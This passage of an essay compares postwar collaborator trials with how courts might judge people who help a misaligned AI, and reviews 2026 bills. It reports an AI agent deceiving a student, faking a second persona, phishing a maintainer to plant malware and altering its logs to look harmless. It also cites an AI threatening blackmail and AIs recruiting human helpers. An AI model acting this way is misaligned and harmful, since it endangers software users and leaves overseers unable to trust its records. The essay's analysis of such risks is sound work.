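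In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to plant malware in myNetwork, an open-source program for scanning networks. Anyone can propose a change to such a program, but a maintainer has to accept it. The agent opened an account on GitHub, which hosted the program, and proposed an update with the malware hidden inside. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed the malware and posted a warning. The agent replied that the update was harmless, then created a second account in the name of Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany, to agree with the first and press the maintainer to accept the update.

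This nearly worked on Demir. In NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, a Reuters story, he recalls wondering whether he had wrongly accused someone. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that he then ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to help him evaluate it. The maintainer agreed with him and rejected the update. The agent had also emailed the maintainer malicious downloads to try to steal his login and accept the change itself.

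If the maintainer had clicked "accept", he would have become an AI's accomplice without knowing it. Even Demir, who recognized that the code was deceptive, did not realize that its author was an AI. "I actually thought it was a human because it was clearly lying to me," he told Reuters.

The agent was pursuing the task that the institute had set, so it is a poor example of an AI that recruits people for long-term aims of its own. In some runs a faulty prompt had made the agents believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules, although AISI found similar behaviour in runs with the right instructions. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. According to the technical report that Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. The case better supports the narrower point that an AI can look for human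 help without revealing what it is.

### Old methods of finding helpers

The agent needed the maintainer for much the same reason that the Germans needed French policemen. It had the technical skill but lacked his authority, and working through him was at that point the quickest way to get it.

Occupiers also depended on local knowledge, such as who lived where. The agent tried to do without it by gathering public information about the maintainer. It noticed that the domain in his email address also appeared in the records of its test network and, according to SC Media, wrongly concluded that infecting his software would give it control of the system it was supposed to attack. An informant who knew the maintainer could have quickly corrected the mistake. Better systems will probably make fewer such mistakes, so an AI's need for informants may shrink faster than its need for people who hold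 keys or signing authority.

The comparison also holds for division of labour, though an AI could take it much further. Each of Knut Rød's squads in Oslo needed only its own list of addresses, but every policeman still saw the people he was putting into a taxi. An AI that hired workers through an online job platform could give one a parcel to carry and another a form to file. Because neither would meet a victim, they would lack the knowledge that made Rød's policemen responsible.

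The history of small first steps also applies. Much as some veterans drifted from Vichy's legion into the Milice, a company could let an AI draft its orders, then let it send them after a quick glance from a manager, and then let it send them unchecked. Each step looks reasonable next to the previous one, which is much the same trap Hannah Arendt described. But most organisations that take these steps will be using a system that does nothing terrible, so having taken them is no evidence of guilt, whereas the men of the Milice knew by 1943 what they were joining.

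People's motives would presumably be as mixed as they were in the war. A technician could fear an AI, want the money it offered and half believe that it deserved to win. An AI might be better than any occupier at finding what would sway a particular person. The SS had to send teams into the camps to pick out prisoners who looked reliable, while an AI that had talked to someone every day for years would already have ample evidence of what he feared and wanted. That would make it even harder to say afterwards which motive had moved him.

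Conversations with an AI leave a text behind, which might give a court better records than the judges of 1945 had, but the AI may have altered that text. In its discussion of the British incident, the American law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that investigators normally treat logs and message histories as traces of what someone did, but an agent can also create and alter them. The agent in that incident edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A court might therefore read an enthusiastic message that the accused never wrote, or miss a threat that the AI had deleted. AISI could reconstruct events because it had run the agent itself. Even then, the agent seemed, in its written reasoning, to treat the targets as real at some points and as part of the test at others.

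### An enemy without a uniform

Judges in the purge seldom had to ask whether a defendant knew whom he was serving. A court trying someone who helped a misaligned AI would have to ask that first. The nearest precedent is probably the trial of Bruno Tesch, the Hamburg supplier of Zyklon B, rather than any trial of a collaborator, because it too depended on what the defendant knew about how his work was used. Tesch's deputy was hanged on little evidence beyond the position he held, and judges in AI cases could easily be tempted to infer knowledge from a person's position in the same way.

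Knowledge also comes in degrees. A person might not know that a client was an AI, or might know but see nothing unusual in that, since millions of people deal with AI systems every day. Or he might suspect that something was wrong and decide not to ask. Only the last case is close to that of the Farben directors, whom the judges acquitted on the Zyklon B charges.

An occupation has a starting date, and the Danish purge law could even specify the day official cooperation ended. A misaligned AI might have been in ordinary use for months before anyone discovered what it was doing, with no change in its name or manner. Its helpers would have done the same work before and after it became wrong, with no event to mark the change.

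Knowing which company made an AI system would not show which side it was on. Demir used one Anthropic model to help expose an agent running on another. A Dutchman in 1942 could not have taken a German order to a second German office and expected help in defeating it. Using another model from the same company may be the best way to resist a misaligned AI, so "working with AI" would be useless as a sign of disloyalty.

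The law of treason would seldom apply either, because it normally requires an enemy state or at least an armed enemy. Article 75 of the French code referred to a foreign power, and Ukraine's law refers to an aggressor state. An AI has no territory or government. If a hostile state controlled the AI, prosecutors might charge someone with helping that state, but helping an AI that acted for itself would fall outside most of these laws.

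The lack of a treason charge seems less serious than it first looks, since treason law had served the victims badly in cases like Rød's. Prosecutors who had to charge murder, kidnapping, fraud or sabotage instead would have to start with the victims. The lack would matter more for milder conduct. National indignity gave the French a way to judge disloyal conduct that was not an ordinary crime, and no one belongs to humanity as a Frenchman belonged to France. But the duty not to help kill or enslave people doesn't depend on nationality, so Timothy Brook's objection has little force here.

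### Blame for the people within reach

After the war, courts tried Germans as well as their helpers. Judges could compare a French or Norwegian policeman's part in a deportation with that of the men who had ordered it. A misaligned AI could not stand trial. Its operators could shut it down or delete it, but few victims would feel that anyone had been held accountable.

The public would presumably direct some of that anger at the helpers, starting with those who were easiest to find. Investigators could easily identify a courier and read the record of his delivery in an afternoon, but they might need years to work out what a large company knew about its own system. The helpers might therefore be tried first, while the public was angriest, as the Danish volunteers were.

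Developers make the problem worse, because they have no real counterpart in the history. Nobody in Oslo or Brussels had built the German army, whereas behind an AI there is a company that trained it, tested it and chose to release it, or an organisation that gave it tools and access. If the malware in myNetwork had spread, the public would have seen that one volunteer maintainer had approved it. Yet AISI had given its agents open access to the internet, and it concedes that it did not reconsider this quickly enough as the models improved. It would have been absurd to decide how guilty the maintainer was without first looking at the people who had the power to prevent the attack and much more reason to expect one.

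Another difficulty is that an AI that gained lasting control of the world might leave nobody able to hold a trial, whereas the governments in exile had Allied armies fighting to bring them home. The threat of a trial would then deter only people who expected the AI to lose. This is an extreme form of Stathis Kalyvas's problem of control, since the helpers an AI needed most would also be best able to see how well it was doing.

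Trials could therefore follow only where people had stopped the AI. Many of those cases would probably be small, and ordinary courts that had never closed would hear them. Postwar courts could usually count the harm, because the occupier had already used the help they were judging, often for years. An accomplice of a failed AI might have done almost no harm while putting other people's lives at enormous risk. The Czech rule, which set an informer's sentence by what happened to his victim, would treat such an accomplice as a minor offender. A court that instead punished him for the worst that might have happened could sentence him too harshly, because the worst case would be mostly guesswork.

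### The objection to "collaborator"

Many people would object to the comparison from the start. In Europe the word "collaborator" still brings to mind deportations and firing squads. Applied to AI, it could smear engineers who do lawful work and people who hold unpopular opinions about the future.

Park and Tegmark show how quickly that can happen, moving within a few sentences from someone who welcomes the displacement of humanity to well-paid specialists at ordinary companies. They recommend moral criticism rather than trials, and cite the case of Benji Smith as a success. Smith, a developer, had used about 25,000 books to build a tool that measured things like word counts and adverb use. Authors were furious that he had not asked them, and he shut it down. They had a fair complaint about consent. But by Park and Tegmark's own account, copyright lawsuits against much larger firms had so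 far achieved little, so the successful pressure fell on one man his critics could reach.

Judging people for their opinions requires even more care. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, one contributor argues that it would probably be good, or at least not bad, if people willingly transferred power to AIs through legal and economic processes. The contributor considers it morally bad, however, for AIs to take power by force. Many readers will find the first view alarming, but someone who holds it might refuse to help a violent takeover and might even report one. Calling that person a collaborator would treat an argument about the future as an act of assistance. France shot Robert Brasillach largely for what he had published, but he had written in support of an actual occupier.

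One answer to the objection is that a graded scheme is meant to prevent such smears. A good set of grades would distinguish a programmer with an ordinary job from a believer, much as the word "accommodation" distinguishes most French people from Déat. This answer has some merit, because people will blame one another after a disaster whether or not anyone has prepared categories, and without categories the loudest accusers are likely to prevail.

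The history only partly supports this answer, because a mild grade also makes it easier to punish people whom a court would otherwise have left alone. The offence of national indignity covered passive party members in this way, and Ukraine's eight-part scale has still been applied to firefighters. A scheme protects lawful work only if it has a clear category for people who did nothing wrong and requires the prosecutor to prove that someone belongs in another.

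Using the label early can also discourage whistleblowers. Park and Tegmark want insiders at AI companies to come forward with damning evidence, and others to give them legal advice and press contacts. But many of the likely whistleblowers are the specialists Park and Tegmark call collaborationists. An engineer who expects to be treated as a traitor whatever she does has less reason to tell anyone what she has seen.

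## How would the historical grades apply to people who served a misaligned AI?

An engineer who helped a misaligned AI could weigh the risk of coming forward only if she knew beforehand how a court would judge her, and no country has settled that. The scheme below, made for this comparison, combines the postwar rules that seem to have worked best. No court has used it, and no author appears to have proposed it. It assumes that people have stopped the AI and that ordinary courts are open.

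### Seven questions, in order

1. What harm did the person help to cause? Dutch special courts punished the betrayal of Jews more severely than other informing.
2. What did he know, and when? The court that tried Bruno Tesch asked whether he knew what his gas was for, and Danish law treated obeying an order differently before and after 29 August 1943.
3. How free was he to refuse? The defence of duress depended on the answer.
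4. How much could he influence? Joachim Drosihn, Tesch's technician, went free because he could not have prevented the deliveries.
5. Did he take the initiative? Bernhard Weiss lost his defence of necessity because he had sought a larger quota of freight cars and prisoners to build them.
6. What did he gain? Denmark made firms give up excessive earnings from German orders, whatever their owners had believed.
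7. Did he stop, or warn anyone? French civic chambers could lift a penalty for later work in the Resistance, and Israel's law of 1950 asked whether a defendant had done his best to avert the consequences.

Harm here means harm the person could foresee, whether or not it happened. This differs from the Czech rule, which graded informers by what happened to their victims.

The order of the questions matters because the early ones can end a case. Someone who neither contributed to harm nor risked causing it should not be judged for his opinions. If he didn't know that harm was likely, and hadn't deliberately avoided finding out, he is innocent however useful he was to the AI. A threat that meets all the conditions of duress excuses him. Someone who only provided an ordinary service is cleared if he lacked influence, but someone who did the harmful act himself is not.

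Initiative, gain and a change of heart can't make an innocent person guilty. They help to place a case in one of four grades:

- No liability.
- Civil measures. The person gives up what he earned from the AI and may lose a position of trust for a fixed number of years. He has no conviction and keeps his vote.
- A lesser offence. He knowingly helped, but the foreseeable harm was limited.
- A grave offence. He knowingly helped to kill, imprison or subjugate people, or to put many lives at risk.

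Stopping early or warning others would normally lower a person's grade by one. Pressure that falls short of duress would shorten the sentence. The prosecutor would have to prove harm and knowledge and, if there was some evidence of a threat, disprove it. Under the German law of 1946, many people instead had to prove that they belonged in a lower category. Choosing between grades would still require judgment, and two fair judges could easily differ by one grade.

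### The courier

The courier has no liability. He didn't know whom he was working for, and nothing about an ordinary parcel would have told him.

Learning that his client was an AI would not change this, because working for an AI is sometimes harmless. *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a paper by the legal scholar Joshua Krook (2026) on people whom AI agents hire, describes RentAHuman, a website where agents post jobs for people. One listing reproduced in the paper asked for someone to meet a man at the door of a Barcelona club with a cold Pepsi.

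His grade changes when he learns what the AI is doing. Suppose he learns from a message that his parcels contain computer parts for a hidden site where the AI means to escape its developers' control. If he sees no further danger to anyone, each delivery he makes from then on is a lesser offence. If he learns that the parts are for a weapon, each delivery after that is a grave one. The deliveries he made before the message stay innocent. Denmark's cut-off date worked similarly, but here each helper would have his own date. Postwar courts give little guidance on someone this ignorant because they hardly ever had to judge one.

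### The data-centre manager

The manager is a harder case because she has begun to suspect something. Supplying power and spare parts is ordinary work, but she has far more influence than the courier, since she could switch the machines off. Doing that on a hunch might cut off other customers who depend on the building, so it is fair to expect her to look into her suspicion and report what she finds.

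If she does neither, civil measures seem right. Her employer and the public relied on her to raise the alarm, and they now have good reason to remove her from that post. A conviction would go too far, though, because a vague suspicion isn't knowledge.

Now suppose a colleague shows her some records of thousands of chips running at full load for a customer who doesn't exist. If she then says nothing, she commits a lesser offence, or a grave one if the records also show preparations for an attack.

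Postwar courts disagreed about people in her position. A British court hanged Tesch's deputy, Karl Weinbacher, after inferring what he knew from little more than his job, while American judges acquitted the Farben directors, who had apparently asked few questions. The scheme would have helped Weinbacher, because it would require evidence of what the manager herself saw. It might have counted against the directors, because it would also treat a deliberate refusal to look as knowledge.

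### The technician

Ruin is a serious threat, but it fails the first condition of duress because it isn't death or injury, so the technician is guilty. If the network he opened held only company records, his offence is the lesser one, and the pressure on him should shorten the sentence considerably. If it controlled a city's water supply, the offence is grave and the pressure counts for less, because keeping his secret mattered much less than the lives he put at risk.

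Such blackmail is plausible. Krook cites an experiment in which an AI system threatened to reveal a user's affair. He treats it as evidence of how an AI might recruit people and doesn't discuss whether being blackmailed would excuse them.

This verdict assumes the technician saw no safe way to report the threat. If his employer had a confidential hotline and a rule against dismissing people who used it, he had a reasonable way out, and he should get little or no reduction.

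Two American tribunals after the war disagreed on a related point. The judges in the Flick trial accepted the general danger of life in Nazi Germany as an excuse for four managers, but the judges in the Krupp trial would not excuse a man who used slave labour to keep his property or position. The Krupp judges seem right, and their rule counts against the technician. Judges would disagree more sharply if the AI had credibly threatened to kill him and opening the network was likely to kill others. The judges in Dražen Erdemović's case split three to two on whether a threat of death can excuse killing innocent people.

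### The official

Suppose the official signs orders that send people to detention. He knows what the orders do, he could resign, and the orders have no legal force without his signature. His offence is therefore grave unless his plea that he chose the lesser evil succeeds.

An official's belief that a successor would do more harm is not enough by itself. A court should also ask whom he saved, what he risked and which orders he refused. Hans Calmeyer, who kept people off the deportation lists, could have answered those questions, but Franz Schlegelberger mostly could not. An AI's drafts might make this plea easier to test, because a court can compare them, if they are genuine, with what the official signed. He has a plea worth hearing if he removed names from the lists, but if he signed every draft unchanged, he can't claim to have softened them and can only guess that a successor would have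 done worse.

The plea fails if an official expands his own duties. If he asks the AI to send him another ministry's detention orders as well as his own, he has taken on harm that nobody assigned him. He might say he wanted to protect those people too, but he would then need to show that he had protected some of them.

Verdicts were more inconsistent here than in any other part of the history. Norwegian judges acquitted Knut Rød because of his services to the resistance, while a French jury convicted Maurice Papon and an American tribunal convicted Schlegelberger. The scheme follows the two convictions rather than Rød's acquittal.

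### The believer

The believer is liable for recruiting others but not for his faith in the AI. If he knew that his recruits would help the AI take power by force, the offence is grave, and his initiative counts against him.

It may be harder to tell what a recruiter for an AI knew than what a wartime collaborationist knew. Marcel Déat could see how Germany treated conquered countries. An AI might promise its followers that nobody would be hurt, and Krook imagines one that generates a fringe religion to inspire the people working for it. A recruiter who sincerely believed such promises, and did not ignore evidence against them, would have known of much less harm and belongs in a lower grade.

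If he had only published essays arguing that the AI ought to win, he would not be liable. Courts have disagreed about this. France shot Robert Brasillach largely for his writing, while Ukraine's law punishes public support for the occupier with a ban on certain jobs. Norway's Supreme Court split seven to four on whether even passive party membership could be treason. English law provides a reasonable test, which is whether the words encourage a particular crime. Krook cites a ruling that a man who hears of a plan to kill someone and replies "oh goody" has given enough encouragement to be an accessory, but an essay about the future of intelligence doesn't encourage any particular crime.

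### The profiteer

The profiteer has committed a grave offence if he knew that the AI meant to harm the people he informed on. He was free to refuse, and without his information the AI might never have found them. He should also lose the money he made by informing.

The informer's grade would hardly change if he hadn't been paid, because someone who informed over a private quarrel would have put the same people in the same danger. What he knew matters far more. If he had sold an address to what he reasonably believed was a debt-collection agency, he would be as innocent as the courier.

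The postwar courts agreed that informers deserved punishment but disagreed about how much the punishment should depend on luck. If an informer told the AI where its opponents lived, but they had moved away the day before, the Czech rule would have given him the lightest sentence for informing. The scheme would put him in the same grade as an informer whose report led to harm, although a judge could reasonably give him a somewhat shorter sentence because nobody was hurt.

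### Krook on the people an AI hires

Krook reaches many of the same results using English law. In all five scenarios he examines, the liability of the hired people, whom he calls taskers, depends on what they knew. An English judge said in 1950 that an accessory must at least know "the essential matters which constitute the principal offence".

Someone who doesn't know they are being used to commit a crime is an innocent agent. In the case of Saunders and Archer, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder but not the wife. Krook's example is an AI that plans a bombing at a sporting event and hires one person to buy fertiliser, another to rent storage space and another to buy tickets. Each job is legal by itself, so a person who did only one of them would be innocent, though someone who suspected a crime and decided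 not to ask might not be.

The Zyklon B trial supports his point about knowledge. But the postwar courts also considered threats and influence, which his analysis of taskers leaves out. Without those factors, the blackmailed technician would look much like the profiteer, since both knew what they were doing.

Krook's scenario for a misaligned agent shows how badly the present rules distribute blame. A user tells an AI agent to make him lots of money, and it creates an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people to set up the company. Krook concludes that neither the user nor the developer would be liable, because neither intended or foresaw the crime, and that the AI can't be held liable. A court could convict only the hired people, who had the least control. He also expects that if nobody can trace the user, the police will have a strong incentive to find some way to hold the hired people responsible.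 This worry is realistic, because the Danish courts dealt with simple volunteers long before contractors.

Krook may also underrate a gap in accessory liability. He argues that a tasker can be an accessory even though nobody can prosecute the AI, because English courts can convict accessories whose principals go free. But in those cases, another person has usually carried out the forbidden act, and Krook writes that the law doesn't regard an AI as capable of acting. If so, someone who knowingly rents servers for an AI's cyberattack might have no principal offender to be an accessory to. A prosecutor could reply that the tasker committed the crime himself, using the AI as a tool, but it would be odd to call the AI a tool if it was giving the orders.

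To close such gaps, Krook proposes strict liability for users and taskers where the risk is common knowledge, meaning they could be found guilty without proof that they knew of the danger or were careless. He makes this proposal in his introduction and conclusion, but when he discusses taskers in detail, he argues only for a duty of reasonable care. Under that duty, someone who accepted a huge transfer of money from an AI without checking anything would be negligent. A courier who checked his client carefully and was still fooled would be innocent under a duty of care but guilty under strict liability.

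The Farben acquittals support the duty of care, because they show that people in responsible positions can escape conviction when a court doesn't require them to ask questions. But a duty to ask would have to fit the job. It could reasonably require a data-centre manager to check the load on her machines, but not a courier to open every parcel.

Criminal strict liability has a much worse record. Norway came close to it with passive party members. Its courts often barely examined their intent, and the state spent the next decade softening the mass of treason convictions that resulted. Ukraine's courts have treated voluntarily taking a post as enough for guilt, and have convicted firefighters. Both examples suggest that when courts don't inquire into fault, they mainly convict people who are easy to find.

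Krook's strongest arguments for strict liability concern developers. He compares them with chemical manufacturers, who are liable for pollution whether or not they were careless, and says that such rules encourage vigilance. This makes sense for a company that can test its product and insure itself, but much less for a courier. For taskers, the closest historical rule to strict liability that worked fairly well was Denmark's recovery of excessive earnings, which took away the reward without calling anyone a traitor. An online job platform might also be a better target than its workers, because it could see the orders for fertiliser, storage and tickets together if the AI had placed them all there.

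### What law exists now

Prosecutors would not need a new law for most of the worst conduct, because murder, kidnapping, fraud and hacking are crimes no matter who suggested them. The believer could also be guilty of conspiracy with his recruits, but the profiteer could not if he dealt only with the AI, because English law requires an agreement between at least two people. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that a British taskforce has explored when employers and professionals could be liable in private law for harm done with AI. Neither the criminal law nor the taskforce's work was written for people who knowingly serve an AI with goals of its own.

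Several bills from 2026 come closer, though they mostly deal with the people who build or run dangerous systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most sweeping American one in late September. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy a system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or one capable of disempowering humanity. Tom's Guide reports in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* that the ban also covers acquiring and distributing such systems.

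When the sponsors announced the plan on 3 September, Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* described prison terms for "the individuals in charge". The bill goes somewhat further and would allow up to 20 years in prison for company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly break its rules. People without decision-making roles would face a ten-year ban from the AI industry, with a review and possible exemptions for whistleblowers, according to Teknofilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno*.

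That lesser penalty resembles national indignity, but it has a fixed term and applies only in the industry where the person broke the rules. It is therefore closer to the civil measures in the scheme.

The bill probably wouldn't cover most of the six helpers. A technician who recklessly let a banned system onto an outside network might count as having deployed or distributed it, but the courier, the official and the profiteer do none of the things it forbids. General federal law punishes people who aid another person's offence, so someone who knowingly helped a company break the ban could be guilty, but that law doesn't obviously cover helping an AI that had escaped everyone's control. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House and Senate versions of the bill are both in committee, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders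 unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, also from September, would direct the federal standards agency NIST to write guidance for organisations on finding AI agents on their networks, verifying who runs them and revoking their access (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). Common Dreams calls the guidelines voluntary, although federal agencies and contractors would have to build the safeguards into their purchases. The sponsors' announcement mentions no offence for helpers. The standards could still matter at a trial, because a court could more fairly ask why a helper hadn't checked who was behind an agent if checking was easy.

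An earlier American bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would impose penalties of up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency shutdown order. According to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu, the bill's duties fall on large AI companies, so the company would pay rather than the manager who kept the machines running.

### The British bill and "another person"

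The British bill comes closest to covering helpers. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented it on 8 September, and the campaign group ControlAI drafted it. Out-Law notes that such private members' bills very rarely become law. The government won't support it but is considering narrower measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would set a maximum sentence of life in prison for developing, deploying or operating a superintelligent system. Section 22 extends this to anyone who participates in activities that contribute to an offence "by another person". If a company knowingly operated such a system, its data-centre manager, and perhaps a courier who delivered spare parts, could be as guilty as its directors.

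A helper has a defence if he can show that he did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known that he was taking part, and took all reasonable steps to make sure that he wasn't. The courier easily meets the first two conditions but might well fail the third, because an ordinary courier would hardly think to take any steps. This rule puts the burden of proof on the person with the least information. It would be fairer to require such steps only of people who had some reason for suspicion.

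The sentencing rules are better. Judges would have to consider the offender's role and control, whether he held senior authority, what he did to limit the risk, and whether he cooperated. These factors overlap with influence and with stopping or warning others. Threats and personal gain aren't on the list, though a judge would presumably still consider them.

The words "another person" create a more basic problem. The draft defines a person as a human being, a company or another body capable of legal liability, and an AI is none of these. Someone could be guilty for helping a system that a company knowingly operates, but might not be guilty for giving the same help to an escaped system running on servers rented under a false name. That is the wrong way round, since the escaped system may well be more dangerous.

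Under Section 5, an AI counts as acting independently even when people are involved, if they are "limited to providing resources, access, or execution at the direction of the system". That describes the manager, the technician and the courier almost exactly. But the clause only helps to measure how capable the AI is and does not cover how to treat the people.

A different clause fits the manager well. It would require a company that supplies computing power to tell the government if it knew or suspected that someone was using that power for an offence under the act. A company that failed to do so without a reasonable excuse could face a civil penalty. This is close to how the scheme treats suspicion, with a duty to report backed by a penalty milder than prison. The clause also depends on an offence under the act, so it might not cover an AI acting alone.

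The draft's ban on deploying and operating an AI covers only systems able to overcome the police, the army or the government. A weaker AI could still recruit many people and do serious harm. The agent that tried to trick a software maintainer in July 2026 would almost certainly fall below the threshold. Some of the draft's other offences cover weaker systems, but they concern research that could lead to superintelligence, skipped precautions and disobeyed government orders, not helping an AI that is already running.

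### What to write down in advance

Legislators can now define the offences before anyone commits them, which the governments in exile mostly did not do. The British draft would take effect three months after royal assent, which gives people fair notice. If a disaster came first, a parliament would be under great pressure to pass retroactive laws. The postwar record suggests that such laws would add little to the case against a murderer, whose conduct was already criminal, and would mainly hurt people like the manager, who could not have known in advance how suspicious she had to be before the law required her to act.

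It therefore makes sense to write laws now for the conduct that existing law covers poorly. One useful clause would treat an AI's acts as a person's acts, but only when judging its human helpers. This would remove the difficulty with "another person" without giving the AI any rights. A second clause would make it an offence for people in a few listed positions to conceal strong evidence that an AI had escaped control. It is just as important to expressly exempt ordinary work, which Ukraine's law does not do.

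Publishing a law is not enough if the people it concerns never hear of it. Many Ukrainians were already cut off from the internet when Article 111-1 appeared, and an AI that controlled communications might also be able to hide or distort the rules. Employers and job platforms could explain the rules in advance, in the contracts and training that technicians and couriers already receive.

The history of pardons matters even more, because a helper who expects the same punishment whatever he does has no reason to stop. Vladimir Gil's brigade changed sides after the partisans offered a pardon. Pierre Pucheu was executed despite a safe conduct, which gave later defectors reason to think that such a promise might be worthless. A statute granting pardons would be more reliable than one official's promise, and it would also cover a clerk who has no troops to offer in exchange.

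ControlAI's draft includes such a way back, which is one of its best features. It requires the government to reduce the liability of anyone who gives useful information about another person's offence before coming under investigation. It also grants immunity to whistleblowers who act in good faith and have taken reasonable steps to prevent breaches. The technician might not qualify for immunity, because he caused a breach himself, but he might get his liability reduced if his information also implicated another person.

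Three details of the draft need more work. The offences would take effect three months after royal assent, but the government would have six months to write the rules on leniency, so for up to three months people could face life in prison with no settled way to come forward. The deadline for informers could be unfair to someone who could not report safely before it passed, as such a deadline would be to many people in occupied Ukraine. The draft also calls for secure and anonymous reporting channels, but a misaligned AI might be able to read messages sent through a channel or set up a false one, so people would need a way to report in person.

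It is harder to decide how far a pardon should go. Gil's men had burned villages, and their pardon left the survivors without justice. The helpers whose defection would hurt an AI most, such as a senior official or an engineer with the right passwords, might also have done the most harm. Offering minor helpers full immunity in return for a prompt report seems fair and seems to give up little. For those who knowingly helped to kill people, a promise of a shorter sentence is easier to defend than immunity, although a government that was losing control might reasonably offer more.

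Such a promise would most help someone like the technician. Once he has opened the network, the AI has a second, worse secret it can use to demand the next favour. If he already knows that reporting the first favour will bring a light sentence or none, the threat of exposure is much weaker.
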